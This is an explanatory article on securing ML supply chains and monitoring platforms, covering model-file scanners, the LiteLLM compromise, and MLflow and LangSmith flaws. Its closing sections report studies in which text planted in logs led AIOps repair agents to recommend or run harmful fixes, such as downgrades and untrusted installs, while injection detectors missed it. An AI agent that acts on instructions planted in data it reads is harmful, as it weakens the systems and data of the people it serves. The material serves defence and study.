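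| Scanner | Malicious models detected | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 4% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 25% |
| Fickling | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | Not measured |

PickleScan missed 44% of the 41 malicious models and ModelScan missed 71%. The true miss rates could be higher, because the 41 include only models that ModelShield found.

Fickling had a high detection rate but also raised many false alarms. It flags functions that aren't on its list of safe ones, and nearly every harmless model in the test used at least one unlisted function. PickleScan's false alarm rate was lower but could still cause alert fatigue. ModelScan raised few false alarms, but it could scan only about 70% of the files.

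An unfinished scan is easy to mistake for a clean one. Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on malicious files packed in ways that a machine learning framework can open but a scanner may not be able to read. None of the three finished scanning any of the files. *Beyond F1* (2026), a benchmark of ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling, therefore measures how often a scanner finishes its analysis separately from how often it reaches a definite verdict. A lender that rejected every file with a scanning error would have blocked ReversingLabs' broken test file, because PickleScan reported an error on it.

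Newer scanners try to determine what a file does instead of looking up the names of its functions. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows a Pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then judges whether each function has a legitimate use in that model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it detected all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Qin and colleagues assembled the test set themselves, and attackers haven't had much time to adapt to the tool.

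ModelShield runs the model in a separate process and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to the internet. Loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of these requests. An earlier tool also monitored them, but 84% of the models it flagged were harmless. Ali and Case reduced such false alarms by tracing each request back to the loading or prediction step that caused it. They tried 29 published tricks for evading scanners, and ModelShield detected all of them. Half of its scans took 12.3 seconds or less.

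This is also monitoring, but it records the computer's behaviour instead of the model's predictions. The lender could run such a test on an isolated machine before deploying a new model. The test would miss code that does nothing while it runs, such as code that waits for a certain date or input. One reverse shell that ModelShield caught had already been on Hugging Face for three days and had been downloaded 108 times.

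### Pinned versions and component inventories

A model scanner wouldn't have helped with LiteLLM, which is ordinary software. Exposure depended on whether a company's installer accepted the newest version automatically. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, used pinned versions, which tell the installer exactly which version to use, and LiteLLM says the image's users were unaffected. But FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM had version rules that would have accepted a malicious release. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs at the time took whatever version was newest.

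For stricter pinning, PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the version and hash of every package an application uses. The installer can then reject a package whose contents have changed. PyPI warns that the command "pip freeze" doesn't create a lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

A lock file is only safe if the packages were safe when an engineer created it. If the lender had updated its lock file during the attack, the file would have recorded the malicious version's hash, and every later install would have passed the check. A library's lock file also doesn't protect people who install the library. Its developers may have pinned LiteLLM on their own machines, but their users' installers follow the library's published version rules.

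Companies can reduce the risk of pinning a bad release by refusing any package less than, say, three days old. This would have kept out both LiteLLM versions, which PyPI removed within hours. However, it can delay urgent security fixes, so some update tools ignore the waiting period for those. The delay also only helps if somebody else discovers the attack in time, and the reverse shell that Ali and Case found had been online for about three days when they detected it.

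If a malicious version is already installed, the lender needs to know which machines have it. A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the software on each machine, including packages that other packages brought in, which people may not know they have. The FutureSearch engineer received LiteLLM through a code editor plug-in.

An inventory can't stop an attack, and it may be out of date. Datadog suggests also searching for version 1.82.6, which was safe, because a service listed with that version may have updated itself since the last inventory. Temporary build machines may disappear before anyone checks, so LiteLLM published programs that search old build logs for the two malicious versions. The inventory also doesn't show whether the malicious code ran. Datadog advises companies to assume that it did unless they can prove otherwise, and to replace every credential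 it could have reached, since stolen keys can still work after the package is removed.

### Restricting outbound connections

The nullifAI reverse shell and the LiteLLM malware both had to connect to an attacker's server. The lender's gateway normally needs to reach only a few model providers and internal systems. If a firewall blocked all other connections, the malicious code could still run and read the gateway's secrets, but it couldn't send them directly to the attackers. The blocked attempt would also give the security team a much clearer warning than a drift score, because a gateway rarely needs to contact an unknown server.

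Attackers can get around such a rule by using a service that the company allows. When the malicious Trivy code couldn't reach its own server, it searched for GitHub credentials, used them to create a public repository in the victim's account, and uploaded the stolen data there. Many build systems need GitHub to fetch code, so a firewall would probably allow the upload. Developers' laptops are harder to restrict than servers because developers need to reach many sites. Some damage also doesn't require data to leave the network. In an earlier stage of the same campaign, attackers erased the files on servers that appeared to be in Iran.

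Records of network and system activity can also help after an attack. Datadog advises affected companies to search for lookups of the attackers' domain names, files the malware created, and unusual requests for stored secrets. These records come from the network and operating systems, and none of the recommended searches uses a model's inputs or predictions. Datadog sells tools for these searches, but any company that collects the records can search them.

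### The risk of adding more tools

Trivy's role in the attack shows that a security tool can give attackers a new way in. LiteLLM's developers ran it to make their releases safer, but it could read credentials it didn't need for scanning. Dholakia and Jaff describe plans to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, pin their tools to fixed versions, sign releases and replace the stored credentials with short-lived ones.

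The last of these, through a PyPI feature called Trusted Publishers, would have stopped attackers from taking a stored PyPI key and using it later. FutureSearch argues that it would have prevented the attack, but that may be too strong. If the malicious scanner still shared an environment with the publishing step, it might have been able to interfere with a release as it happened, so separating the two matters as much as the type of credential. The lender should apply the same rule to any monitoring software it installs beside a model, and give that software access only to the records it needs.

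## MLflow and LangSmith: attacks on the monitoring platform

An investigation into almost any attack on the lender would depend on the monitoring platform's records. Investigators would replay stored applications, search old conversations for a backdoor's trigger, and use the recorded hashes to identify which model answered each customer. These methods work only if the records are genuine and complete, and NIST's AU-9 control is meant to protect them. Researchers have found flaws in two widely used platforms, MLflow and LangSmith, that let outsiders add false records or steal real ones.

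### False traces in MLflow

MLflow is an open-source platform that data science teams run on their own servers. It records experiments, stores models, tracks which version of each model is in use, and now also collects traces from AI applications. Login is optional, and in versions up to 3.9.0, part of the server could stay open to anyone able to reach it even after an administrator turned login on.

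CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* traces the flaw to the way MLflow combines two web frameworks, Flask and FastAPI. Flask handles MLflow's older routes (server addresses that each handle a particular kind of request), and FastAPI handles the newer ones. MLflow looked up a permission check for each FastAPI request, but the lookup only recognised routes belonging to MLflow's model gateway. It found no check for any other FastAPI route, so the server treated those routes as unrestricted. They included the route that receives traces from applications and a group of routes that start and manage jobs on the server.

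The administrator had little reason to suspect anything, because the website still asked for a password. CrowdSec considers this worse than having no login. An administrator who knows a server is open can at least keep it off the public internet.

An outsider who can add traces can change what the platform reports about a model. Suppose the lender's customer-service assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day, an automatic check flags about 3% of them as faulty, and the platform raises an alert at 5%. An attacker's planted instructions raise the true rate to 8%. If the attacker also sends 1,000 false traces of faultless conversations, the platform counts 80 faulty conversations in 2,000, or 4%, and raises no alert. The attacker could also send false traces of bad answers, so that engineers waste time on a model that works or replace it with an older version.

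The lender could discover the false traces by comparing them with a record the attacker can't access, such as the model provider's bill, which would cover about 1,000 conversations that day, not 2,000.

The flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, is CVE-2026-2652, and its severity score is 8.6 out of 10. CrowdSec gives this timeline for 2026:

- February 18: MLflow's maintainers fix the code.
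- February 20: They release the fix in version 3.10.0.
- May 15: The CVE entry appears.
- June 24: CrowdSec releases a rule that detects attempts to use the flaw.
- July 20: CrowdSec records the first attempt.

A team that installed updates promptly had the fix five months before the first recorded attempt. But a team that waited for security notices had no CVE entry for 12 weeks showing that the update was urgent, while anyone who read the public code changes could have worked out the flaw. Attacks may also have started before July 20, since CrowdSec had no rule to detect them until late June. It is also slightly uncertain which version first fixed the flaw. GitHub's advisory lists 3.11.0 as the first version confirmed to be safe, and CrowdSec recommends installing that version or later.

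In the 17 days after the first attempt, CrowdSec logged 352 signals from 129 internet addresses, with a peak of 67 in one day. These figures count attempts and don't show how many succeeded. CrowdSec classed 79% as efforts to take over the server, 17% as preparation for ransomware and 5% as data theft. It doesn't explain how it inferred the attackers' goals, and it sells tools that block such attacks. However, the published method for finding vulnerable servers supports CrowdSec's view that attackers mainly want control of the server. The method sends one empty request to the job routes and checks whether a list of jobs comes back, and it doesn't use the trace route. CrowdSec reports no case in which anyone forged traces.

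Attackers have reason to target the job routes, which can give them control of the server. According to *CVE-2026-0545* (2026), an entry on a closely related flaw from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, an outsider may be able to run code if the server allows jobs and at least one approved job can do something powerful, such as run system commands. An MLflow server also tends to hold credentials for a company's storage, databases and computing. Even if an attacker wanted only those credentials, the records would be in doubt, because someone who can run code on the server can probably edit the trace database directly.

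MLflow has since changed the rule behind the flaw. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the project's announcements, shows that version 3.16.0, released on September 4, made authorisation "fail-closed" by default. If a developer adds a route but forgets its permission check, the server should now refuse requests to it. This doesn't guarantee that every check is correct. Version 3.17.0, released on October 7, contained more than a dozen security fixes, including one that limits logged-in users' job searches to their own jobs.

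### The password in the configuration file

A correctly protected route is little help if attackers know the administrator's password. MLflow's configuration file contained the default username "admin" and password "password1234". When the server first started with login turned on, it created an administrator account with these credentials unless the operator had supplied others.

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend that pays researchers for reporting flaws, reported this flaw to MLflow on October 14, 2025, and published it as ZDI-26-111 on February 19, 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) states that an attacker could use the credentials to run code as the administrator, and lists version 3.16.1 as the fix. MLflow released that version on September 17, 2026, eleven months after the report.

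Part of the delay may have come from a disagreement over who was responsible. Gopinath (2026), in *The Password Was “password1234”. It Was Shipped That Way on Purpose*, describes reporting the same password in April 2026. He quotes a reply that this wasn't a remote vulnerability, because an operator had to turn on the login and ignore the documented advice to change the password. The maintainers agreed to add a warning when the server starts. Gopinath answers that an operator's mistake is separate from what an attacker needs, which was only the published password. His argument is stronger from the lender's point of view, because a security control has to work even when a busy engineer skips a step in the manual, and attackers routinely try default passwords first.

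The fix can also give false reassurance. Tenable's *MLflow < 3.8.0 Authentication Bypass (ZDI-26-111)*, a check for a widely used security scanner, treats version 3.8.0 as safe. The check reads only the version number and doesn't try the password, so a server running 3.12 could pass and still accept "password1234". Even upgrading to 3.16.1 may not be enough. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, the project's guide to access control, explains that the setting applies only when the server first creates the administrator account, so an existing account would presumably keep its old password. The lender can check quickly by trying to log in with that password.

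Replacing it with another weak password wouldn't help much, since MLflow's guide states that there is no limit on the number of login attempts.

### Stolen data and keys in LangSmith

LangSmith is a commercial observability platform from LangChain, whose software many developers use to build applications on language models. Customers can use LangChain's cloud version or run their own copy. Miggo Security, which found one of LangSmith's flaws, reports that the platform processes nearly a billion events a day.

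The table covers four flaws that became public between June 2025 and July 2026.

| Flaw | What an attacker could obtain | Fixed | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSmith | Prompts, files and model access keys of people who ran a malicious shared agent | November 6, 2024 | No evidence found |
| CVE-2026-25750 | A logged-in user's session, with access to any traces that user could read | December 2025 | No evidence found |
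| CVE-2026-25528 | Copies of traces, sent to an address the attacker chose | By February 9, 2026 | Advisory gives no information |
| CVE-2026-59152 | Files from a company's own server, if the attacker could also read its traces | By June 19, 2026 | Advisory gives no information |

The AgentSmith vulnerability involved LangSmith's public library of prompts and ready-made agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. An agent's maker could configure a proxy, a server that passes a user's requests on to the model. According to The Hacker News, researchers at Noma Security found that an attacker could upload an agent that used a proxy they controlled. Anyone who tried the agent would send that proxy their prompts, attached files and often their OpenAI access key. The proxy could return the model's normal answers, so the user would notice nothing. If a company copied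 the agent into its own workspace, the leak would continue.

Noma reported the problem on October 29, 2024, and LangChain fixed it eight days later, adding a warning for people who copy an agent with a custom proxy. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* reports that neither company found evidence of attacks, and that LangChain considered private agents and its core platform unaffected. However, fixing the library doesn't disable any stolen keys. *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025) quotes a consultant who advised anyone who had used a malicious proxy to replace their keys. As in the LiteLLM attack, a thief who used the keys directly would bypass the company's monitoring.

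The shared library has since had a similar problem. The security company Corgea describes a flaw in which an application loading a public prompt could also load an attacker's connection settings, which would send its model requests to the attacker's server. An attacker with a company's LangSmith key could plant such a prompt among the company's own. A platform that supplies prompts to a live application can therefore change what the application does, as well as record it.

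The account takeover flaw, CVE-2026-25750, was in LangSmith Studio, an interface for developers. The link that opens Studio can tell it to fetch data from a server other than LangSmith's own. Studio didn't check whether that server was trustworthy, so an attacker could create a link to the genuine LangSmith site that specified the attacker's server. When a logged-in user's browser opened the link, it sent that server the user's session token, which shows LangSmith that the user has already logged in.

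Miggo Security explains that a hostile web page could open the link automatically, without the victim typing a password or clicking on anything suspicious. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-25750* describes an attack that depends on persuading someone to click. Either way, the attacker has to get a logged-in user to open a page or link. The stolen token expired after five minutes, but a program can copy many traces in that time. If the victim had enough authority, the attacker might also have created a much longer-lasting access key before the token expired.

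Miggo Security reported the flaw on December 1, 2025. Miggo gives two dates for the cloud fix, December 15 and December 20. It says the update for self-hosted copies, which customers had to install themselves, came out on December 20. Studio now sends requests only to servers that the customer has approved. LangChain announced the flaw on January 7, 2026, and said it had found no evidence of exploitation.

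The remaining two flaws were in LangSmith's software development kit (SDK), the code that developers add to their applications to produce traces. When a request passes through several of a company's servers, the servers send each other tracing details so that their records are added to the right trace. These details travel in headers, which are short fields attached to web requests. The SDK could also accept such headers from senders outside the company.

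CVE-2026-25528 involved a header that could list extra addresses where the server should send copies of a trace. According to OSV's *LangSmith Client SDK Affected by Server-Side Request Forgery via Tracing Header Injection* (2026), an attacker could add their own address, and the server would send it the full trace, including the model's inputs and outputs. The trace would probably cover only the attacker's own request, which may be why the flaw's severity score is just 5.8. It could still reveal the system prompt and any internal documents the assistant had read but not shown to the user. Version 0.6.3 of the Python SDK and version 0.4.6 of the JavaScript SDK ignore such addresses.

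CVE-2026-59152 worked in the opposite direction. Corgea's *LangSmith SDK TracingMiddleware* reproduces the advisory, which describes two errors. First, the SDK copied a field from a tracing header into the trace without checking it, so an outsider could name a file on the server as an attachment. Second, a check meant to stop the server from opening the file looked for the wrong type of data and never took effect. The server then read the file and uploaded it to LangSmith with the rest of the trace.

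An outsider could trigger the upload but not collect the file, because it went to the company's own LangSmith workspace. Collecting it required permission to read traces there, which a contractor or junior employee might have. Someone whose job was to review the assistant's answers could have read the passwords on the server that ran it. GitLab's *GHSA-f4xh-w4cj-qxq8* (2026) scores the flaw at 7.7 and lists version 0.8.18 as the fix.

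Restricting a server's outbound connections would have hindered the LiteLLM malware, but it helps with only some of these flaws. If the lender's server could send data only to known addresses, including LangSmith, the copies in CVE-2026-25528 would not have reached the attacker. The same rule would have allowed the upload in CVE-2026-59152, which went to LangSmith, and would not have protected the stolen session token, which left from an employee's browser. For the two SDK flaws, the simplest precaution is to remove tracing headers from all requests from outside the company.

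### Why trace stores hold so much

A customer might ask the lender's assistant why a payment failed. The trace of that request would contain the system prompt, the customer's message, the query the assistant sent to the accounts database, the account record that came back, and the reply. In the lender's own systems, these are stored separately, with different permissions. Developers can read the system prompt but perhaps not customer accounts, and support staff can read accounts but not the database queries. The trace puts copies of everything in one place, where anyone with permission to read traces can see them.

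Engineers want detailed traces because they show where a wrong answer came from. If an assistant quotes the wrong balance, engineers need to know whether the query, the record or the model was at fault. Miggo Security notes that LangSmith can mask chosen inputs and outputs, but that traces often keep the raw details needed for debugging. It says a thief could find sensitive material in them, including database queries, customer records and source code.

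Many platforms can automatically log the settings and data of each step, so traces can also contain access keys that nobody chose to record. According to Releasebot, MLflow 3.17.0 removed model credentials from the traces of applications built with CrewAI, a framework for agents. Before that fix, someone who could read those traces could have found a working key to the company's model account.

The amount of stored data grows with the retention period. At 1,000 conversations a day, a 90-day store holds 90,000, and one stolen login could expose them all. An attacker who broke into the assistant would see only the conversations that took place during the break-in.

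Miggo Security recommends removing sensitive data before it reaches the monitoring platform. This limits what a thief can take, but it can also remove evidence an investigator needs, such as a backdoor's trigger or a planted instruction. One compromise is to replace names and account numbers with codes calculated using a secret key. Engineers could still see that two conversations involved the same customer, but only someone with the key could identify the customer. The lender could keep the full text for a shorter time in a separate store that few people can open.

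### How a hash chain reveals a changed record

Access controls make it harder to change records, but an investigator also needs to know whether anyone has succeeded. A tamper-evident log makes changes to old records visible. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the hash of each record depends on the hash of the record before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

H is a hash function, the kind used to fingerprint files. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so the example below uses a toy version that starts from zero, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new record, and keeps the last two digits. The three records are the default risks that the lender's model predicted for three applicants. An intruder later changes the second applicant's recorded risk from 47% to 9% to make that applicant's approval look legitimate.

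| Record | Original risk | Original hash | Risk after the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12% | 12 |
| 2 | 47% | 7 × 12 + 47 = 131, so 31 | 9% | 7 × 12 + 9 = 93 |
| 3 | 8% | 7 × 31 + 8 = 225, so 25 | 8% | 7 × 93 + 8 = 659, so 59 |

If the intruder edits only the risk, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 93 as the second record's hash, while the log still contains 31. The intruder could replace the second hash with 93, but then the third hash would no longer match, even though the third record is unchanged.

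An intruder with full control of the log can recalculate every later hash and save a new, consistent chain that ends in 59. The lender can detect the change only if it kept a copy of the original final hash, 25, somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. The lender can also use that copy to detect deletions. If the intruder removes the third record, the remaining two form a valid chain, but it ends in 31 instead of 25. AU-9's separate repository and write-once storage are suitable places for the copy, and hashes are so small that the lender can store one every minute using very little storage space. An intruder could still rewrite any records added since the last copy.

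The toy hash has only 100 possible values, so the intruder could easily find another false record with the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do this for a standard function such as SHA-256.

A chain doesn't show whether a record was true when it arrived. Suppose an outsider uses the open MLflow route to send a false fourth record with a risk of 3%. The platform calculates 7 × 25 + 3 = 178, keeps 78, and adds the record to the chain. Every hash matches, and so does the next copy in the separate store. The chain then protects the false record just as it protects the real ones, and an honest engineer who deleted it would appear to have tampered with the log.

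### Authenticating the sender

The platform has to verify who sent each record before adding it to the chain, to keep false records out. Requiring a password or access key on the trace route would have stopped the outsiders in the MLflow case. But if all the lender's applications share one key, an intruder who steals it from a minor test program can send traces that appear to come from the loan model. Each application should have its own key, and a key for sending traces shouldn't also let its holder read them.

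A stronger method is for each application to sign its records, much as a publisher signs a model. The loan model's server would sign three things together:

- its own name
- a counter that goes up by one with each record
- the record itself

The platform would check the signature with the server's public key, then store the signature with the record. An outsider couldn't produce a valid signature without the private key, and neither could an intruder on the monitoring platform, which holds only public keys. With an ordinary access key, the platform checks the key when the record arrives, but the check leaves no proof, so an intruder on the platform could insert a false record that looks as if it had passed.

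The counter reveals missing and repeated records. If the platform receives numbers 501, 502 and 504 from the loan model, number 503 is missing. If it receives 502 twice, someone may have copied a genuine record and sent it again. A gap can also have an innocent cause, such as a network fault. According to Releasebot, MLflow silently dropped traces from applications whose logins failed before version 3.16.0, which made these failures appear as errors. With counters, the lender would have seen the gap whichever program had lost the records.

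Signatures don't protect against an attacker inside the application that signs. Malicious code like that in LiteLLM could read the signing key and sign any trace, so the lender would still need the model provider's logs for comparison. A signature also verifies only who sent a trace. If a customer types a false statement into the assistant, the assistant will correctly sign a trace that contains it. This becomes dangerous if an automated repair agent later treats the statement as fact.

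### What the two platforms offer in 2026

The documentation for MLflow and LangSmith covers parts of what AU-9 asks for.

| | MLflow | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|
| Reading traces | All users can read by default; administrators can restrict traces separately since version 3.17.0 | Depends on workspace permissions, with optional rules based on tags |
| Deleting records | Requires the highest permission level for experiments and models | Reversible for a few hours through the normal interface; immediate and permanent through a database script |
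| Audit log | None in the guide to access control | Enterprise plans only; entries kept for up to 400 days |

By default, every new MLflow user can read the experiments and conversations stored on the server. This suits a small research team that wants to share its experiments, but it is a poor choice for a server that also stores customers' conversations. In version 3.17.0, an administrator can let a reviewer see an experiment but not its traces. The new permissions apply to all the traces in an experiment, so an administrator can't hide one sensitive conversation and leave the rest visible.

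MLflow's guide doesn't describe any log of who read, changed or deleted what. A company could reconstruct some of this from its web server's records, if it kept them.

LangSmith does have such a log. According to LangChain's *Audit logs*, each entry shows the time, the person, the operation and whether it succeeded. Operations include creating an access key, deleting traces, changing an alert rule and shortening the retention period. After the account takeover flaw, an entry for an unexpected new access key would have been a useful warning. But a customer on a cheaper plan has no audit log and would find it harder to tell whether anyone had misused a stolen session.

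The audit log mainly records changes, though LangChain has added some operations for reading data, including traces, which matter for detecting theft. Its published list of logged operations does not include adding a trace, so an outsider who sent false traces to LangSmith would probably leave no entry in the log. The lender would have to look for them in the traces themselves.

LangChain has described the audit log as "tamper-resistant". That could mean anything from strict permissions to a hash chain, so a company that plans to rely on the log as evidence should ask LangChain which it means. How well the log resists tampering also depends on who runs the software. On a self-hosted copy, an administrator can turn on the log with one database command, and someone with the same access could presumably turn it off.

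LangChain's *How do I delete traces and runs in LangSmith* explains that a normal deletion request marks traces as pending, and the platform removes them a few hours later, which leaves time to undo a mistake or an attack. For self-hosted copies, LangChain also supplies a script that deletes traces directly from the database. The script bypasses the interface whose operations the audit log records, so it probably leaves no entry there. A company may need the script to comply with a customer's request to erase personal data, but it should limit who can run it and keep a separate record of each use.

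The lender can add some of the missing protection. LangChain describes how to copy audit entries to an outside security system on a schedule, and LangSmith can export traces in bulk. The lender could send both to an account that the platform's administrators can't access, calculate a hash chain over the copies, and keep the latest hash in write-once storage. If an intruder later deleted traces or audit entries from LangSmith, the lender could detect the deletion by comparing the remaining records with the copies. The copies would contain the same prompts, keys and customer records as the originals, so the second account would need protection at least as strong as the first.

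## Poisoned telemetry and automated repair

A correctly signed trace can still contain false text that a stranger typed. An engineer reading the trace can ignore that text, but an AI agent that uses the trace to repair the system might follow it. Vendors increasingly sell such agents as a way to turn alerts into action, and New Relic (2026) has linked its own to Amazon's so that they can investigate incidents together.

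In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use telemetry to make these agents do harm. They released a first version in August 2025 and an expanded, peer-reviewed version at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

### How an agent investigates a fault

An AIOps (AI for IT operations) agent is a language model with tools to read logs, metrics and traces and, often, to run commands on a company's servers. Suppose errors on the lender's website suddenly increase and an alert starts the agent. It checks the metrics, the affected server's logs and the server's settings, then decides on a likely cause. It then proposes a repair to an engineer or passes the repair to another agent to carry out.

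Amazon's DevOps Agent follows the first of these routes. According to Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026), an alarm can start the agent automatically. The agent reads firewall logs and recent configuration changes, then presents a plan for review.

Outsiders can influence what the agent reads because applications record the details of failed requests, which engineers need to find faults. If someone tries to log in to the lender's website with an unknown username, the log will often include the name they typed. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a provider that records requests faithfully also passes on any text an attacker put in them, so a log is an untrusted input when a language model reads it.

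The false traces in MLflow came through a route that should have been closed. Here, the lender's own application records a real event, and only one field is misleading.

The attacker in Pasquini and colleagues' study has no special access and knows nothing about the agent. The attacker's automated tool sends the public website many faulty requests, which contain a plausible but false explanation of the errors they cause and recommend a repair that would weaken the system. Some of this text ends up in the telemetry, and the errors set off the alert that starts the agent. The agent finds the explanation while looking for a cause and adopts the repair.

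In a poisoned telemetry attack, the agent keeps working on its task but relies on false evidence, whereas ordinary prompt injection is meant to make a model abandon its task.

### What happened in 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues used AIOpsLab, a public test suite that runs realistic applications for agents to repair. They tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs, running each of the 36 combinations five times. The harmful repairs were installing software from an attacker's source, downgrading a program to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair.

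The attack succeeded in 90% of the trials:

| What varied | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade 93%, attacker's software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The hotel application was the hardest to attack because outsiders could influence only the web addresses in its traces, and encoding garbled the text they inserted there. In the online shop, the attacker's tool produced only five or six affected records for every 100 requests, but the agent usually still read one.

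An agent that runs on a schedule instead of waiting for an alert is also vulnerable. Pasquini and colleagues attacked one that used Flash and GPT-4.1, the combination that had resisted best, and succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

Existing defences against prompt injection barely helped. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 detected none of the planted text, and a research tool called DataSentinel detected 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean records. These detectors look for text that tries to override a model's instructions, but the planted text looked like a technical diagnosis. When Pasquini and colleagues planted ten standard prompt injections instead, none succeeded, and the agent often recognised them as an attack. A company that tested its agent only with standard injections would therefore miss this weakness.

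The 90% figure depends on a language model's judgment of whether each repair matched the attacker's aim, although Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors. The figure also includes recommendations that an engineer might have rejected. The tested models dated from August 2024 and April 2025, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate.

However, an engineer might not find them easy to reject. In one test, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and included it in its diagnosis. A reviewer who checked the version would have found it correct, which would have made the false diagnosis more convincing.

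### A related test on eight models

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) ran a similar test on eight models in April 2026. He wrote the planted text himself and placed it directly in cloud logs and other records instead of attacking a running application. He ran each of the 32 attacks five times on each model. His software intercepted the commands, so none of them ran.

The table shows how often a model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. In one condition, the instructions allowed the model to investigate and fix problems. In the other, they required it to report its findings without carrying out any fixes.

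| Model | Allowed to fix | Told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model clearly matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result and never issued the planted command. However, it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text may still have influenced its decisions. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless logs, so it would be a risky repair agent even if nobody attacked it.

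Shah also found that commercial guardrails failed. Microsoft's detected one of the 32 attacks, Google's detected none, and Amazon's didn't inspect the results of an agent's tools. The guardrails did detect the same text without the log formatting around it. Shah's paper is a single-author preprint, and he didn't test any commercial agents. But like Pasquini and colleagues, he found that detectors are weak.

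### Removing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, hides every field that outsiders can influence, whether or not the content looks suspicious.

Before deploying the agent, the defender sends the application requests with a unique marker word in every field an outsider could fill in. Any telemetry field where the marker turns up is treated as untrusted. A language model then writes patterns that locate these fields in loosely structured records. While the agent runs, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of the untrusted fields with labels such as "User#12". The same content always gets the same label, so the agent can see that 500 failed logins used one name without being able to read the name. Engineers can still open the original record.

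Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with this defence in place, and none succeeded. To test whether the missing text made the agent less useful, they gave it 12 repair and diagnosis tasks three times each, without any attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it.

Both results are encouraging, but they show less than they seem to. The attack and the defence used the same tool to find fields that outsiders could influence, so the test was unlikely to reveal a field the tool had missed. The agent also failed five of the 12 tasks every time, with or without the defence, so the defence could have worsened its results on only seven. The tasks involved faults such as a wrong port number or a missing database user, which an agent can diagnose without customers' text. If the lender's website failed only for customers with an accent in their names, the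 labels would hide the accents, which would be the most useful clue.

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can miss fields if the search is incomplete or a record has no regular structure, and they recommend checking the patterns by hand. The defence also can't stop an attacker who compromises the agent's tools or its other sources of information. The lender would presumably have to repeat the search whenever a software update added new log fields.

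A more basic problem is that AIOpsShield depends on outsiders' text rarely being needed for repairs, which is true of servers but not of models. When an assistant gives a wrong answer, an engineer mainly needs to see the customer's question, and a drift monitor for a loan model can't work without applicants' incomes and debts. A monitoring platform could hide usernames and browser details from a repair agent, but it would have to let some untrusted content through.

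### Limits in current products

Vendors already know that logs can carry an attack. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Google's cloud assistant followed text that outsiders had planted in a customer's logs and could show the customer a phishing link. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had fixed it. The fix stopped log summaries from displaying clickable links under misleading text but, as described, didn't stop the assistant from reading the planted text.

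AWS relies mainly on a similar limit. Its security guide for DevOps Agent lists logs as a possible source of prompt injection, and states that the agent's own tools can't change a customer's resources, except to open tickets and support cases. The agent also can't edit the journal of its actions. These limits hold even if the model follows injected instructions. But tools that customers add may lack the same limits. The guide also makes customers responsible for ensuring that connected data sources contain trustworthy data, which is hardly possible for the logs of a public website. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), AWS has since introduced a successor, AWS Ops Agent, that helps to resolve problems as well as investigate them. Customers who switch should check whether the same restrictions apply.

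Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has broader powers. Microsoft says it can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, including commands that grant new permissions. In the default Review mode, an engineer has to approve changes to Azure infrastructure, while in Autonomous mode the agent makes them immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Autonomous mode for test systems and trusted recurring tasks. The lender's website would be a poor candidate for it, since anyone on the internet can write to the site's logs.

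An agent that can't change anything may still leak data. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports advice against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside in one agent. An agent that reads the lender's traces already has the first two, so the lender should restrict where the agent can send messages.

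### What an untrusted record may trigger

Monitoring platforms without a language model can also have this problem. If a rule retrains the loan model whenever PSI exceeds 0.25, outsiders' records can trigger retraining. By the earlier calculation, an attacker who supplies about a fifth of a batch can push PSI that high. The attacker would then control when the model is retrained and could supply about a fifth of the new data.

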